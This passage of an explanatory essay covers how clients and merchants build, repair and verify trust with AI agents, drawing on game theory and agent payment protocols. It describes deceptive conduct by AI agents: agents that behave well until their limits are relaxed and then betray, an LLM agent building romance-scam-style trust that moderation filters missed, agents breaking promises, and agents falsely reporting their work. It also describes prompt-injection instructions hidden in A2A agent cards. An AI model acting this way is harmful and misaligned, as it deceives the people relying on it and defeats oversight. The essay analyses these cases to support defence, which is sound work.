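Starting small raised joint payoffs only in the last case, where trusting was riskiest. It lowered them in the baseline, and the differences in the two middle cases were not statistically significant. Trustors' behaviour in the all-or-nothing game explains most of this pattern. In relationships that lasted at least two rounds, 22% of baseline trustors refused to trust in both of the first two rounds. With three computers that always betrayed, 61% did, and there was little cooperation. When a low stake was available, many trustors who would otherwise have refused took part.

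When trustors could start small, between 54% and 69% of them chose the low stake in the first round, depending on the conditions. The theory's strategies, which start low and stop after a betrayal, were the most common type of play in all four gradual games and earned trustors the most on average. Among the common strategies, starting at the high stake and continuing until a betrayal earned the least.

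However, trustors earned significantly more in the gradual game than in the all-or-nothing game only under the fourth set of conditions, although the theory had allowed for a gain in the other three as well. One reason is that trustees honoured the high stake more often when no smaller stakes were available. Kartal and colleagues suggest that small tests may lead trustees to think that cheating is normal or that the trustor doubts their goodwill, so some who would have been honest no longer feel obliged to be. The gradual game may also have made participants think harder about what paid best. If the first explanation is right, a client that visibly tests a well-meaning freelancer may get worse treatment as a result. An AI agent would not necessarily react this way, but its owner might.

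### When caution costs both sides

In the baseline game, the two players earned 98 points between them when the trustee honoured a high stake, and 54 when the trustee honoured a low one. Testing an honest partner with a low stake therefore lost them 44 points, 24 for the trustor and 20 for the trustee. When most partners are honest, most tests lose points this way.

Joint payoffs are an imperfect measure of the harm, however, because they include what cheats take. When a trustor is betrayed at a high stake, the joint payoff is still 80 points, all of which go to the cheat. Part of the apparent loss from starting small is therefore money kept from cheats, which a trustor would not regret and a market designer should not either.

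Even if the cheats' takings aren't counted, testing can lose more points than it saves. Suppose 40% of partners are honest and cheats betray at the first opportunity. A low-stake test gains the trustor an average of 2.4 points, but each honest trustee loses 20, an average of 8 across all trustees. The trustor still has reason to run the test, because the loss falls on the trustee. If 80% of partners are honest, the trustor also loses 15 points by testing. People who underestimate strangers' honesty, as participants did in several studies by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, may keep testing well beyond the point where it benefits them.

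Microcredit may be a real example. Kartal and colleagues note the common complaint that first loans are too small to be useful to borrowers, and they knew of no field study showing that such cautious schedules are best. A non-profit lender would have particular reason to find out, because it cares about borrowers as well as repayment.

### Choosing the steps

A trustor that starts small has to choose a test. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, studied this choice for companies in rich countries that buy from suppliers in poorer ones. They drew on a 1992 survey by Egan and Mody, in which American buyers often began with a small order, perhaps for a simple product, to see whether the supplier's managers and workers could meet their requirements. One buyer said, "I do not invest in plant X but in Mr. Y."

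In Rauch and Watson's model, a buyer that finds a supplier can invest in a large project immediately, run a pilot, or look for someone else. The pilot has some chance of revealing whether the large project would succeed, and the buyer can improve that chance by spending more on the pilot. The buyer should run a pilot when the odds of success are middling, keep looking when they are poor, and invest immediately when they are very good. A pilot is also more attractive when the large project is risky or when finding another supplier would be expensive. A buyer that runs a pilot should spend more on it when the large project is more valuable, because an inconclusive pilot delays that project.

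The importer can replace a doubtful AI translator with another in seconds, which by this reasoning is a point against long trials. But switching easily helps little if all the candidates look alike, and in that case a good trial is worth running.

The more a pilot resembles the real order, the more the client learns from it. The importer would learn little from ten short standard letters about how the translator handles a 40-page lease, so it should pick ten of the 200 contracts at random. Random choice also makes the trial harder to recognise, and so makes it harder for the translator to save its best work for it. Rauch and Watson assume that the buyer's inspectors keep dishonesty in check, so their pilots mainly measure ability. A client without inspectors needs its trial to measure willingness too.

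The importer must also decide what counts as a pass. As it can't read the originals, it could pay a second translator to check a few clauses. But a pass at a low stake is weak evidence of how the translator will behave at a high one. In the baseline gradual game, human trustees honoured 59% of the low stakes they received in the first round and only 24% of the high ones. In a questionnaire afterwards, many said they had copied the honest computer at the low stake in the hope of being offered more.

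On some jobs, the trustor can avoid large stakes altogether. The importer could split its $60 order into 20 batches of ten contracts and pay $3 in advance for each batch after checking the previous one, so a seller that disappeared would take at most $3. But each batch must be useful on its own, so this wouldn't work for a computer program, which is useless when half-finished. Twenty rounds of checking also take time, and the importer needs the work by morning. Tomašev and colleagues note that negotiating, writing contracts and verifying results all add overhead, which may exceed the value of a small task if the safeguards are elaborate.

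Raising the stakes is more dangerous when both sides know which deal will be the last, because the largest sum is then at risk when the partner has no future business to lose. Kartal and colleagues cite an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2004) with a fixed number of rounds, in which successful relationships between employers and workers started with high wages and high effort instead of building up to them gradually. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson saw players start small with only two rounds to play, so a known ending doesn't rule the method out, but it leaves less time to benefit from a low first stake.

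### Graduated authority for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents and call it graduated authority. An agent with little evidence in its favour works under strict limits, such as a cap on the value of each transaction and compulsory oversight. The client relaxes these limits as the agent earns trust, and an agent with a strong reputation works with little intervention. The client is staking access and discretion as well as money. The importer might first give the translator ten contracts that contain nothing confidential, with a $3 limit and a check on every file. After several good batches, it could raise the limit to $20, add confidential contracts and check one file in five.

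Under the framework, the danger of a task affects how much freedom an agent gets, whatever the agent's record. For routine work that the client can easily undo, a trusted agent may hold standing permissions. For sensitive work in a field such as healthcare, the agent gets access only when needed and only for that task, with a person's approval where appropriate. The framework treats irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a financial trade, more strictly than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. This suggests that a client can move an agent quickly through the stages where the client can correct its mistakes, but should be slow to let it send payments.

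The framework also includes what Tomašev and colleagues call circuit breakers. If an agent's reputation score falls suddenly or a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour, the client's software immediately cancels the agent's permissions and those of any agents it has hired. An agent that hires another can pass on only the access needed for that part of the job.

These rules suit an agent that is incompetent or impatient, because its failures will probably appear while its limits are tight. They protect less well against an agent that behaves well to get those limits relaxed. A circuit breaker that reacts to a falling score does nothing until somebody has noticed a breach. Tomašev and colleagues count cheaper monitoring among the benefits of higher trust, but a patient cheat can exploit the lighter scrutiny. The permissions that expire after each task are a better defence, since they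 limit what even a highly trusted agent can take at one time.

The importer should also lower the limits again if it learns that the translator's owner has changed the underlying model.

### Partners that wait

Romance scams show how well scammers can use patience to deceive people. The scammer befriends a victim online over weeks or months before asking for any large sum, so by then the victim has seen a long record of pleasant conduct. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Keeping up good behaviour for a long time used to take a lot of labour, which limited how many victims a gang could pursue.

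The researchers then tested whether a language model could build trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a trained staff member, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since far surpassed. The volunteers gave the AI agent significantly higher trust scores. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% complied with the AI agent's request, compared with 18% for the human's.

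The experiment was small, and most of the volunteers came from a university community. They had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, which no real victim has to do, and installing an app is much less risky than sending savings. The two partners also recommended different apps, which could account for some of the gap. The human partners had only six hours' training, so experienced criminals might have done better. Still, the result shows that a machine can keep up a friendly relationship for a week and then get people to install an app. Insiders reported that forced labour was still cheaper than AI models, but Gressel and colleagues expected that advantage to shrink as AI prices fell.

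Automatic filters didn't help. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial moderation tools on 250 simulated conversations from the trust-building stages. The tools flagged at most 19% of them, and every flag was a false alarm about an innocent remark. One of the tools had caught nearly all of a set of simulated tax scams, which contain open threats. The messages in a romance scam are friendly and individually harmless, so a filter that judges them one at a time has nothing harmful to detect. Gressel and colleagues recommend checking whole conversations for signs such as rapidly growing intimacy followed by talk of money.

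A trustor faces the same difficulty with a patient business partner who plans to betray them, because that partner behaves like an honest one until the betrayal. More small tests will not expose the plan, but the trustor can keep each stake below the amount that would make betrayal worthwhile.

For a selfish partner, that amount depends on the value of future business. Suppose the translator makes $55 profit on each of the importer's jobs, and each job has a 75% chance of being followed by another. Future jobs are then worth 55 × 0.75/(1 − 0.75) = $165 to the translator, so it would steal if that brought in over $165 more than honest work on the current job. If the importer pays $60 in advance, the translator gains only $5 by cheating and has good reason to deliver. If after 50 such jobs the importer sends $5,000 in advance for a much larger one, the translator has a strong reason to keep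 the money, and the 50 jobs it delivered are no evidence that it won't.

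## Responding to a broken promise

Suppose the translator has done several jobs for the importer, then returns 30 of 200 contracts garbled. This is a breach, a failure to do what a partner promised or what the client had reason to expect. It may have been an accident, such as a server crash. The translator's model may be unable to read scanned pages, though it could still be a good choice for typed ones. Or the owner may have skimped to save money, in which case it will probably do so again whenever it expects to get away with it.

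The importer can look for clues to what went wrong. If the garbled files are all scans, the translator probably can't read scans. If it did well on the clauses that the importer usually checks and badly on the rest, it was more likely cutting corners on purpose. It counts in the translator's favour if it reported the problem before the importer found it. Often, though, the importer still can't be sure and has to act on a probability.

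### How much one failure should count

Suppose 80% of translators are good and fail on 5% of jobs, while the other 20% are bad and fail on half. If the importer tried 1,000 of them once each, it would expect failures from 40 of the 800 good ones and 100 of the 200 bad ones. A translator that fails its first job therefore has a 40 in 140, or 29%, chance of being good.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, also shows how trust recovers. A good translator is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 times as likely as a bad one to complete a job, so each completed job multiplies the odds that the translator is good by 1.9. The odds after the failure are 40 to 100, or 0.4. After five completed jobs they are 0.4 × 1.9⁵ = 9.9, a probability of 91%. A second failure straight after the first would have lowered the probability to 4%.

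A failure matters much less after a long record. If the translator had completed ten jobs before its first failure, the importer should still be more than 99% confident that it is good.

Even if there is only a 29% chance that the translator is good, the next job is more likely to succeed than fail, because bad translators deliver half the time. The chance of success is 0.29 × 95% + 0.71 × 50%, or about 63%. If the importer pays $60 for work worth $100, it gains an average of $3 by hiring the same translator again. An untried translator from the same market has an 86% chance of delivering, for an average gain of $26. The importer should therefore switch unless finding and briefing a replacement would cost more than about $23.

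These calculations assume that bad translators fail at random. A strategic cheat can deliver five small jobs perfectly to win back the importer's confidence. If all cheats do this, the clean jobs are not evidence of honesty, and the importer's belief should stay at 29%. A cheat can also fail so rarely that its failures look like honest accidents. If it fails on only 10% of jobs, one failure should lower the importer's initial belief from 80% to only 67%.

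### When retaliation follows an accident

The best-known response to a breach in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. This punishes cheating immediately and lets cooperation resume as soon as the partner cooperates again.

Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose players A and B both use it, and A defects by accident in round 5. In round 6, B copies that defection while A copies B's cooperation from round 5. In round 7 they swap roles, and they keep alternating until one of them makes another mistake. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The next mistake may restore cooperation or leave both players defecting for 1 point each. Over a very long game, the average falls to 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

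Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by sometimes ignoring a defection. The documentation for egttools, a software library for evolutionary game theory, gives the probability of forgiving as

min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}

where *R* is the payoff when both cooperate, *T* the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *P* the payoff when both defect, and *S* the payoff for cooperating against a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so the player forgives one defection in three.

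The first term keeps a player from gaining by defecting once. A single defection gains 2 points immediately, but the partner then retaliates two times in three, and each retaliation takes 3 points from the defector, for an average loss of 2. If the partner forgave more often, an occasional defection would leave the defector better off. The second term does the same for permanent defection, which would leave the defector better off if the partner forgave more than half the time. When the partner forgives one time in three, an accidental defection leads to an average of two retaliations before the players cooperate again.

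Patrick Grim recounts that Nowak and Sigmund showed in 1992 that generous tit-for-tat wins out over the strict version in simulated populations whose members make random errors. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generosity works well against players who haven't adapted to errors, but that a contrite version of tit-for-tat restores cooperation even faster against players who have. A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. A translator could do this by accepting a reduced fee for the garbled job and doing the next one properly.

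In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested how people cope with such errors. They had 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another. In the main games, a computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the game.

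Players cooperated 32% of the time when the benefit was 3 points and between 49% and 61% when it was larger. In the three games with larger benefits, players who had seen only cooperation until their partner's first defection kept cooperating 63% to 67% of the time. Many participants said they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. In a version of the largest-benefit game without errors, players in the same situation kept cooperating only 42% of the time. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's database of replications.

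Fudenberg and colleagues then simulated how many points various strategies would earn against the mix of strategies that participants had used:

| Strategy | Benefit 3 | Benefit 4 | Benefit 5 | Benefit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Stop cooperating for good after one defection | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Stop for good after two bad rounds in a row | 2.4 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
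| Tit-for-tat | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Retaliate only after two defections in a row | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |

When cooperation is valuable, ending it for good after one defection is a serious mistake. Waiting for a second defection before retaliating earns only slightly more than strict tit-for-tat, and a partner who knows the rule can defect every other round without ever being punished. A firm that gives its purchasing agent a lenient rule would therefore do well to keep the details private or make the leniency partly random. When cooperation is worth little, being patient with defectors is a losing strategy.

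### The lasting effect of a lie

A client may find it easier to forgive poor work than a lie about it. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied this with 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22. In each of seven rounds, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, which tripled it to $18. The researchers secretly controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Even participants who kept the money learned what the partner would have returned.

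Half of them received false promises before the first two rounds, such as "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you." Before the third round, the partner sent a promise to return $9 from then on, an apology, both, or nothing.

Among participants who hadn't been lied to, the promise raised the chance of passing the money in round 3 by 58 percentage points. By round 6 the promise made no significant difference, because participants who received no message had seen the partner behave well and trusted it about as much. The apology had no significant effect at any stage of the recovery.

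Deception did lasting damage. Among participants who received no later message, those who had been lied to were still 36 points less likely to pass the money in round 6, and the researchers estimated from their model that the long-term difference was 37 points. A new promise after the lies raised trust in round 3 by only about 7 points. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that the lies made the earlier betrayals look intentional. For the same reason, the importer should worry more about a translator that falsely claims to have checked every file than about one that merely did a poor job.

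The experiment probably makes recovery look easier than it is. Outside the laboratory, a client who leaves after a breach never sees the partner's later good conduct. The apology was also weak, since it included no explanation or offer of repayment.

### Choosing a response

A client can usually begin with a mild response and move to a harsher one if that fails. Clear proof of a large theft justifies skipping the mild ones.

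Asking for an explanation takes almost no effort and may reveal an accident before either side retaliates. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small language model, play prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer reversed 10% of moves. Agents with no instruction to be kind or deceitful returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the time when they couldn't communicate and 22% when they could. But agents told to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and the possibility of error gave them an excuse. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) studied similar games with people in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* and found that most messages about intentions were honest. Messages increased cooperation when the rewards for cooperating were high and reduced it when they were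 low.

The most persuasive explanation may not be the most informative. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study in which a robot repaired trust best by blaming outside causes for its failure, and worst by blaming its own lack of integrity. A dishonest translator therefore has good reason to blame a server crash, so the importer should ask for details it can check, such as when the crash happened and which files the translator was processing.

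Demanding repair helps the client whatever caused the breach. The translator could redo the 30 files for free or refund part of the fee. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of research on people and machines, reports that apologies and explanations can be enough after minor breaches, but severe ones call for compensation and commitments with clear deadlines. A promise to improve is risky for whoever makes it. According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had offered no response.

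Repayment is a less reliable sign of future conduct when the partner is an AI agent. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents running the same model that one had just defected against the other. The defector could apologise and offer to take on some of the other's penalty points. Claude Opus 4.8 offered this compensation in 14 of 30 trials, but both agents then cooperated in only 3 of those 14, compared with 9 of the 16 in which it only apologised. Mistral Large 3 offered compensation every time, and both agents cooperated only once. GPT-5.5 offered it in 29 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8, and both agents cooperated in all of them. Because the models chose whether to offer compensation, the experiment can't show that compensation caused the cooperation, but it does show that the same gesture can precede very different behaviour in different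 models. The importer should collect the refund without treating it as proof that the partner has reformed.

Lowering the stake lets a partner win back trust while limiting what it can take. This suits a partner that probably broke its promise by accident or through lack of ability. The importer could return to $3 batches, leave out scanned pages, and say how many clean batches would restore the full order. This gives a good translator a reason to stay, but a cheat can also deliver clean batches until the full order returns, so that order should still be too small to make stealing worthwhile.

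Safeguards allow larger dealings to continue when trust is low. The importer might pay only after a second translator has checked the work, or require a deposit that the first translator forfeits after another failure. But such safeguards also make it harder for trust to recover. Schweitzer and colleagues cite experiments by Malhotra and Murnighan (2002) in which binding contracts hindered the growth of trust, because people attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract.

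Leaving makes sense when a replacement offers better prospects, and the risk of losing a client can deter cheating. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that deceptive agents died out in simulated populations where agents played in pairs and could exchange messages, since honest agents could stop cooperating with a cheat. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, the honest agents couldn't exclude the cheat from the benefits, and a single deceptive agent earned 7.1 points a round while its three benevolent partners earned 1.4 each. But a client that leaves after any failure will also lose good partners. If good translators fail on 5% of jobs, such a client keeps each one for 20 jobs on average.

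Warning others protects clients who haven't yet dealt with the cheat. It also means the cheat can lose more than one client, unless its owner can return under a new name. But an honest translator could lose many clients if a single accident is mistaken for cheating, and AI agents could spread the warning within seconds. So the importer should hear the translator's side first, and then report what it can prove, for example that 30 of 200 files were unreadable and the translator refused to redo them, so that other clients can judge for themselves whether the translator was dishonest.

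## Checking identity, authority and conduct

Clients can act on a warning about a cheat only if they can recognise the cheat. Merchants have a similar problem with AI agents that come to buy. Suppose the importer tells its agent to buy a document scanner for at most $300 from one of two named shops. When the agent visits the first shop's website, it looks much like the bots that copy prices or test stolen cards. The shop needs to find out which agent it is, who is responsible for it, what it may buy and how much it may spend. Afterwards, the importer will want to know whether the agent did what it reported.

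Banks run similar checks on people under "know your customer" rules, and the payment industry calls the new version "know your agent". IT Finanzmagazin's *Know Your Agent* (2026) reported on 11 September that the payments company Ant International was working with Mastercard and Visa on a framework of that name. In November, Daly's *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (2026) reported pilots by Visa, BILL, Billtrust and Kinexys by J.P. Morgan. Birch's *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026) notes that Visa announced live purchases by agents across Europe in July, with more than 30 card issuers and merchants taking part.

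### Which agent is this?

Websites have traditionally identified bots by their software's stated name and their network address, and a bot can fake both. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay use digital signatures instead. A developer registers its agent with the card network, keeps a private key secret, and lists the matching public key in the network's directory. The agent signs each request with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that that exact request was signed with the matching private key.

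*Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) explains how Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, checks an agent's signed request for a shop. Cloudflare looks up the public key named in the request and checks that the request hasn't expired, which takes an hour in the paper's example. It also checks a one-time code, so that a thief can't copy an old request and send it again. The shop can see from a label whether the agent is browsing or paying. Finally, Cloudflare rebuilds the signed text from the request and tests the signature against the key.

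A valid signature shows that someone with a registered key sent this request recently, but not that only the rightful owner has the key, or that the agent is honest or good at shopping. A fraudster who gets through registration can sign every request correctly, so the signature is only as reliable as the network's vetting. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* therefore overstates what the check does when it tells merchants that it ensures a request comes from a trustworthy source.

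The agent behind the key may also change. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (2026), Jared Sine, an executive at the internet company GoDaddy, gives the example of a supplier that buys a purchasing agent, keeps its name and software, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. Sine says the Agent Name Service would let others check who operates an agent and whether its owner or software has changed. GoDaddy contributed to that standard, which is now a Linux Foundation project.

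The importer's agent should check the shop as well. If the shop runs its own agent, the two agents may communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for agents from different developers. Each agent that offers services through A2A publishes an agent card, a file with its name, its skills and the address where others send requests. The card need not name the company behind the agent or carry a signature, since specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists both fields as optional.

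*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that use these cards. A fraudster can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that clients send their work to the fraudster. A fraudster can also hide instructions in the card's description, which the client's language model reads and may obey. A signature protects against the altered copy if the client already knows the right key. The signer puts the card into a standard format, so that the same card always produces the same text, and signs that text. If anyone changes a character of the text, the signature no longer matches.

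But a fraudster can sign its own card, including any hidden instructions in it. Ghumare stresses that the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key, and A2A has no standard registry to help. Signing a card and checking the signature are both optional, according to AG2's developer guide *Card Signing*, and a signature doesn't protect a client that skips the check.

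### Who answers for the agent?

A registered key lets the shop trace an agent to its developer, but the customer owes the money and may later dispute the charge. Under Visa's protocol, the agent can send data showing whether the customer already has an account with the shop, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Under Mastercard's draft standard, Verifiable Intent, a card provider issues the customer a signed credential containing the customer's email address, the last four digits of the card and a public key for the customer's device. When that device signs a permission for an agent, others can trace the permission to a cardholder. The draft doesn't cover how providers enrol people, so the shop depends on each provider's checks.

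If the customer is a company, the shop also has to know whether the company is real. Birch points out that a well-signed credential is of little use if the chain of authority behind it starts with a shell company. Registration with a card network doesn't by itself give the shop legally recognised proof of who the agent acts for. Birch hopes the European Union's rules on electronic identity and signatures can provide that proof.

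Verifying a company's identity doesn't show whether it plans to cheat, but if it does cheat, the shop will know whom to sue and whom to refuse next time.

### What may the agent do and spend?

The importer's agent may belong to a real company and still have no permission to buy a $900 scanner. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with this through mandates, which are signed statements of what a customer allows. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay and how much. Following AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go like this:

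1. A manager at the importer reads the limits on a screen that no language model controls, and approves them. The software behind the screen signs "open" mandates listing the two shops, the acceptable scanners, the $300 limit and the agent's public key.
2. The agent picks a $280 scanner, and the shop signs the basket, which fixes the goods and the price.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket. These include a hash of it, a short code computed from the text that would change if anyone altered the text.
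4. The company that holds the importer's card details checks the payment against the $300 limit and releases a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed and that it meets the importer's conditions. It then takes the payment, and the agent receives signed receipts.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a shop that is unsure what the customer wants can require a person to approve the final basket.

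These limits matter because agents are easy to fool. In a prompt injection attack, text on a web page or in a message tricks an agent's language model into following an attacker's instructions. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes nobody can yet prevent this, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. If a malicious page persuades the importer's agent to buy the worst scanner on the approved list, the importer loses at most $300 on that purchase.

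However, a hijacked agent might break AP2's rules by signing for two scanners under the same mandate. Payment companies may reject the second purchase, but the protocol doesn't require them to. The importer should therefore ask its card provider whether it enforces the limit across purchases.

Verifiable Intent creates a similar chain of signatures. Mastercard developed it with Google and announced it in March 2026, in Fourez's *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, explains that AP2 defines how a customer's permission is created and shared, while Verifiable Intent defines how others verify it. Google and Mastercard have contributed both to the alliance for standardisation. When an agent shops unsupervised, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) uses three layers:

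| Who signs | What the layer contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Card provider | The customer's identity and device key | About 1 year |
| Customer's device | The limits on the purchase and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Agent | The final basket and payment | About 5 minutes |

Software can enforce the limits on price, payee and shop, but it treats descriptions such as brand, colour and size as background information. If the importer asks for a compact scanner without listing exact models, the agent could buy a large one and still be within its authority.

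A permission that lasts 30 days is also a problem if the importer changes its mind on the second day. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. The alternative is revocation, where the issuer cancels a permission early and tells everyone who might rely on it. *AAP* (2026), a draft internet standard, would spread news of cancellations between organisations within a fixed maximum time. Until the news arrives, a shop that checks only signatures and expiry dates will still accept the cancelled permission.

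Authority becomes harder to trace when agents hire other agents. If the importer's agent gives a price-comparison agent a budget of $20, that agent shouldn't be able to give a third agent authority to spend $50. *ZTIP* (2026), another draft, would let anyone trace each agent's authority back to the original principal and confirm that no agent had passed on more than it received. *Agentic JWT* (2025) proposes tying each action to a registered user request and a step in an approved workflow, so the price-comparison agent couldn't use its permission to place an order. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegation between shopping agents.

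An agent that needs more authority partway through an A2A task can pause and ask for it. Ghumare notes that pausing doesn't grant that authority, and that permission for one step shouldn't carry over to later ones. Any password or key should go directly to the agent that asked for it, because every agent in a chain can read what is sent through the chain.

Some agents present no credentials because they work inside the customer's browser. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that a website may be unable to tell such an agent from its owner. Loosemore therefore recommends limiting actions, whoever seems to be taking them. A shop could cap spending, ask the customer to confirm anything unusual or irreversible, issue a receipt, and provide a way to undo the purchase.

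### Did the agent do what it reported?

If the importer disputes the scanner purchase, AP2's mandates and receipts show what the importer allowed, what the agent ordered and whether the payment succeeded. The records contain hashes of one another, so each side can recompute the hashes to confirm that the records belong together. The records don't show whether the right scanner arrived. AP2 and Verifiable Intent also don't settle who pays when an agent stays within its limits but buys the wrong thing, since both leave dispute resolution to others.

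Services are harder to check than goods. If the translator reports that it used its best model on all 200 contracts and reviewed every file, the importer could ask for a log of the work. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so if someone changes an old entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. *SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN* (2026), a draft standard, condenses the log into one hash and puts that in the agent's access token, so anyone who has kept the token can detect a later change. But these checks can't detect an entry that was false when written, such as "file reviewed" for a file the translator never reviewed.

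The importer can test some entries by repeating the work, which computer scientists call re-execution. This is simple when the same input always gives the same result, as when a program checks that every file opens. Language models often word their answers differently each time, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the translator cheated. *SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN* therefore requires a signed input and output for AI steps instead. The signatures tie the translator to a particular text, and a second translator can judge its quality. Re-execution can take as much work as the original job, and a client able to rerun everything would have little reason to hire anyone.

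Hardware attestation can show which program did the work. Some processors run software in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. The importer compares this hash with that of the program it was promised. If the hash covers the model and the program also signs each translation, the importer can confirm that the translator didn't switch to a cheaper model. The importer must trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has broken the chip's protection.

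A zero-knowledge proof can establish the same fact without relying on a chip maker. The translator publishes a hash of its model. With each translation, it supplies a mathematical proof that this model produced this output from this input. The importer can check the proof without seeing the model, which the translator may want to keep secret. But producing such a proof for a large model takes far more computing than running the model, so it would be hard to justify on a job that costs $5 to run.

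Neither method shows the importer whether the translation is accurate. The promised model may still mistranslate a lease, so someone who knows both languages has to check the result.

### How often to check

A computer can verify a signature almost instantly, so a shop can check the identity and authority of every agent that visits. Reviewing a translation takes much more work, so the importer can review a random sample of jobs, as long as it samples often enough to make cheating unprofitable.

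As with any penalty, what matters is its size multiplied by the chance of proof, and random checks let the importer set that chance. If a breach is worth *G* to the translator, the importer checks each job with probability *q*, and exposure costs the translator *L*, cheating doesn't pay if

*qL* ≥ *G*

which means that the importer must check at least a share *G*/*L* of jobs.

For example, the translator might save $4 in computing by running all the contracts through a cheap model. In the earlier example, the importer's future business was worth $165 to the translator, which would lose that business if caught. The importer therefore needs to check at least 4/165 of jobs, or about one in 41 (2.4%). If a second translator charges $20 per check, checking costs an average of about 50 cents a job. If a check catches the cheap model only half the time, the importer has to check twice as often.

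The translator must not be able to predict the checks. If the importer inspects every 41st job, the translator can use the cheap model for the other 40. The importer must also keep checking when it finds no cheating, since that is the result it should expect if the checks are working. Once the translator realises that the checks have stopped, it can cheat safely. A purchasing agent with a fixed rule may be better at keeping up the checks than a manager looking for costs to cut.

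No amount of checking deters a breach that is worth more than the penalty, such as a $200 theft in this case. But if ten similar clients share their results and would all leave after a proven breach, the translator stands to lose $1,650. Each client then needs to check only about one job in 400.

The formula covers only deterrence. Penalties don't make an incompetent translator competent, so the importer may want to check a new translator more often than the formula requires.

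### What the checks cost

Proof of authority can reveal more than the customer wants. If the shop learns that the importer would pay up to $300, it may raise the price of a $280 scanner. AP2 therefore puts the budget in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, and the shopping conditions in the checkout mandate, which goes to the shop. The agent can also hide fields in each mandate that a party doesn't need, without invalidating the signature. But AP2 allows shops to process their own payments, and those shops may still see the budget. The stable key that identifies an agent could also let companies track it from shop to shop.

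Checks that keep out malicious bots also shut out honest agents that lack the right credentials, such as those whose developers haven't registered them. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let shops that block most automated traffic admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard. In *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, Mastercard likewise promises that only verified agents can start transactions. A shop could instead let unregistered agents browse freely and buy cheap goods, with a person confirming each purchase, and raise the price limit for agents that cause no trouble.

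Finally, shops and customers come to depend on whoever issues the credentials. Visa and Mastercard each host their own directory. If a criminal got a false entry into one, the fake agent would look genuine to every shop that relied on that directory. If a network removed an honest agent by mistake, the agent could lose access to all those shops. The World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), written by the head of the FIDO Alliance, argues for shared standards over proprietary schemes. The alliance develops such standards, so it has an interest in that outcome. But shared standards would make it easier for a shop to accept credentials from several issuers, though it would still have to decide which issuers to trust.

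## Letting a partner inspect how one decides

A software agent can let its partner read the program that will make its decision before either side takes a risk, which people can't do. Game theorists study this kind of inspection in program games, where each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs a move.

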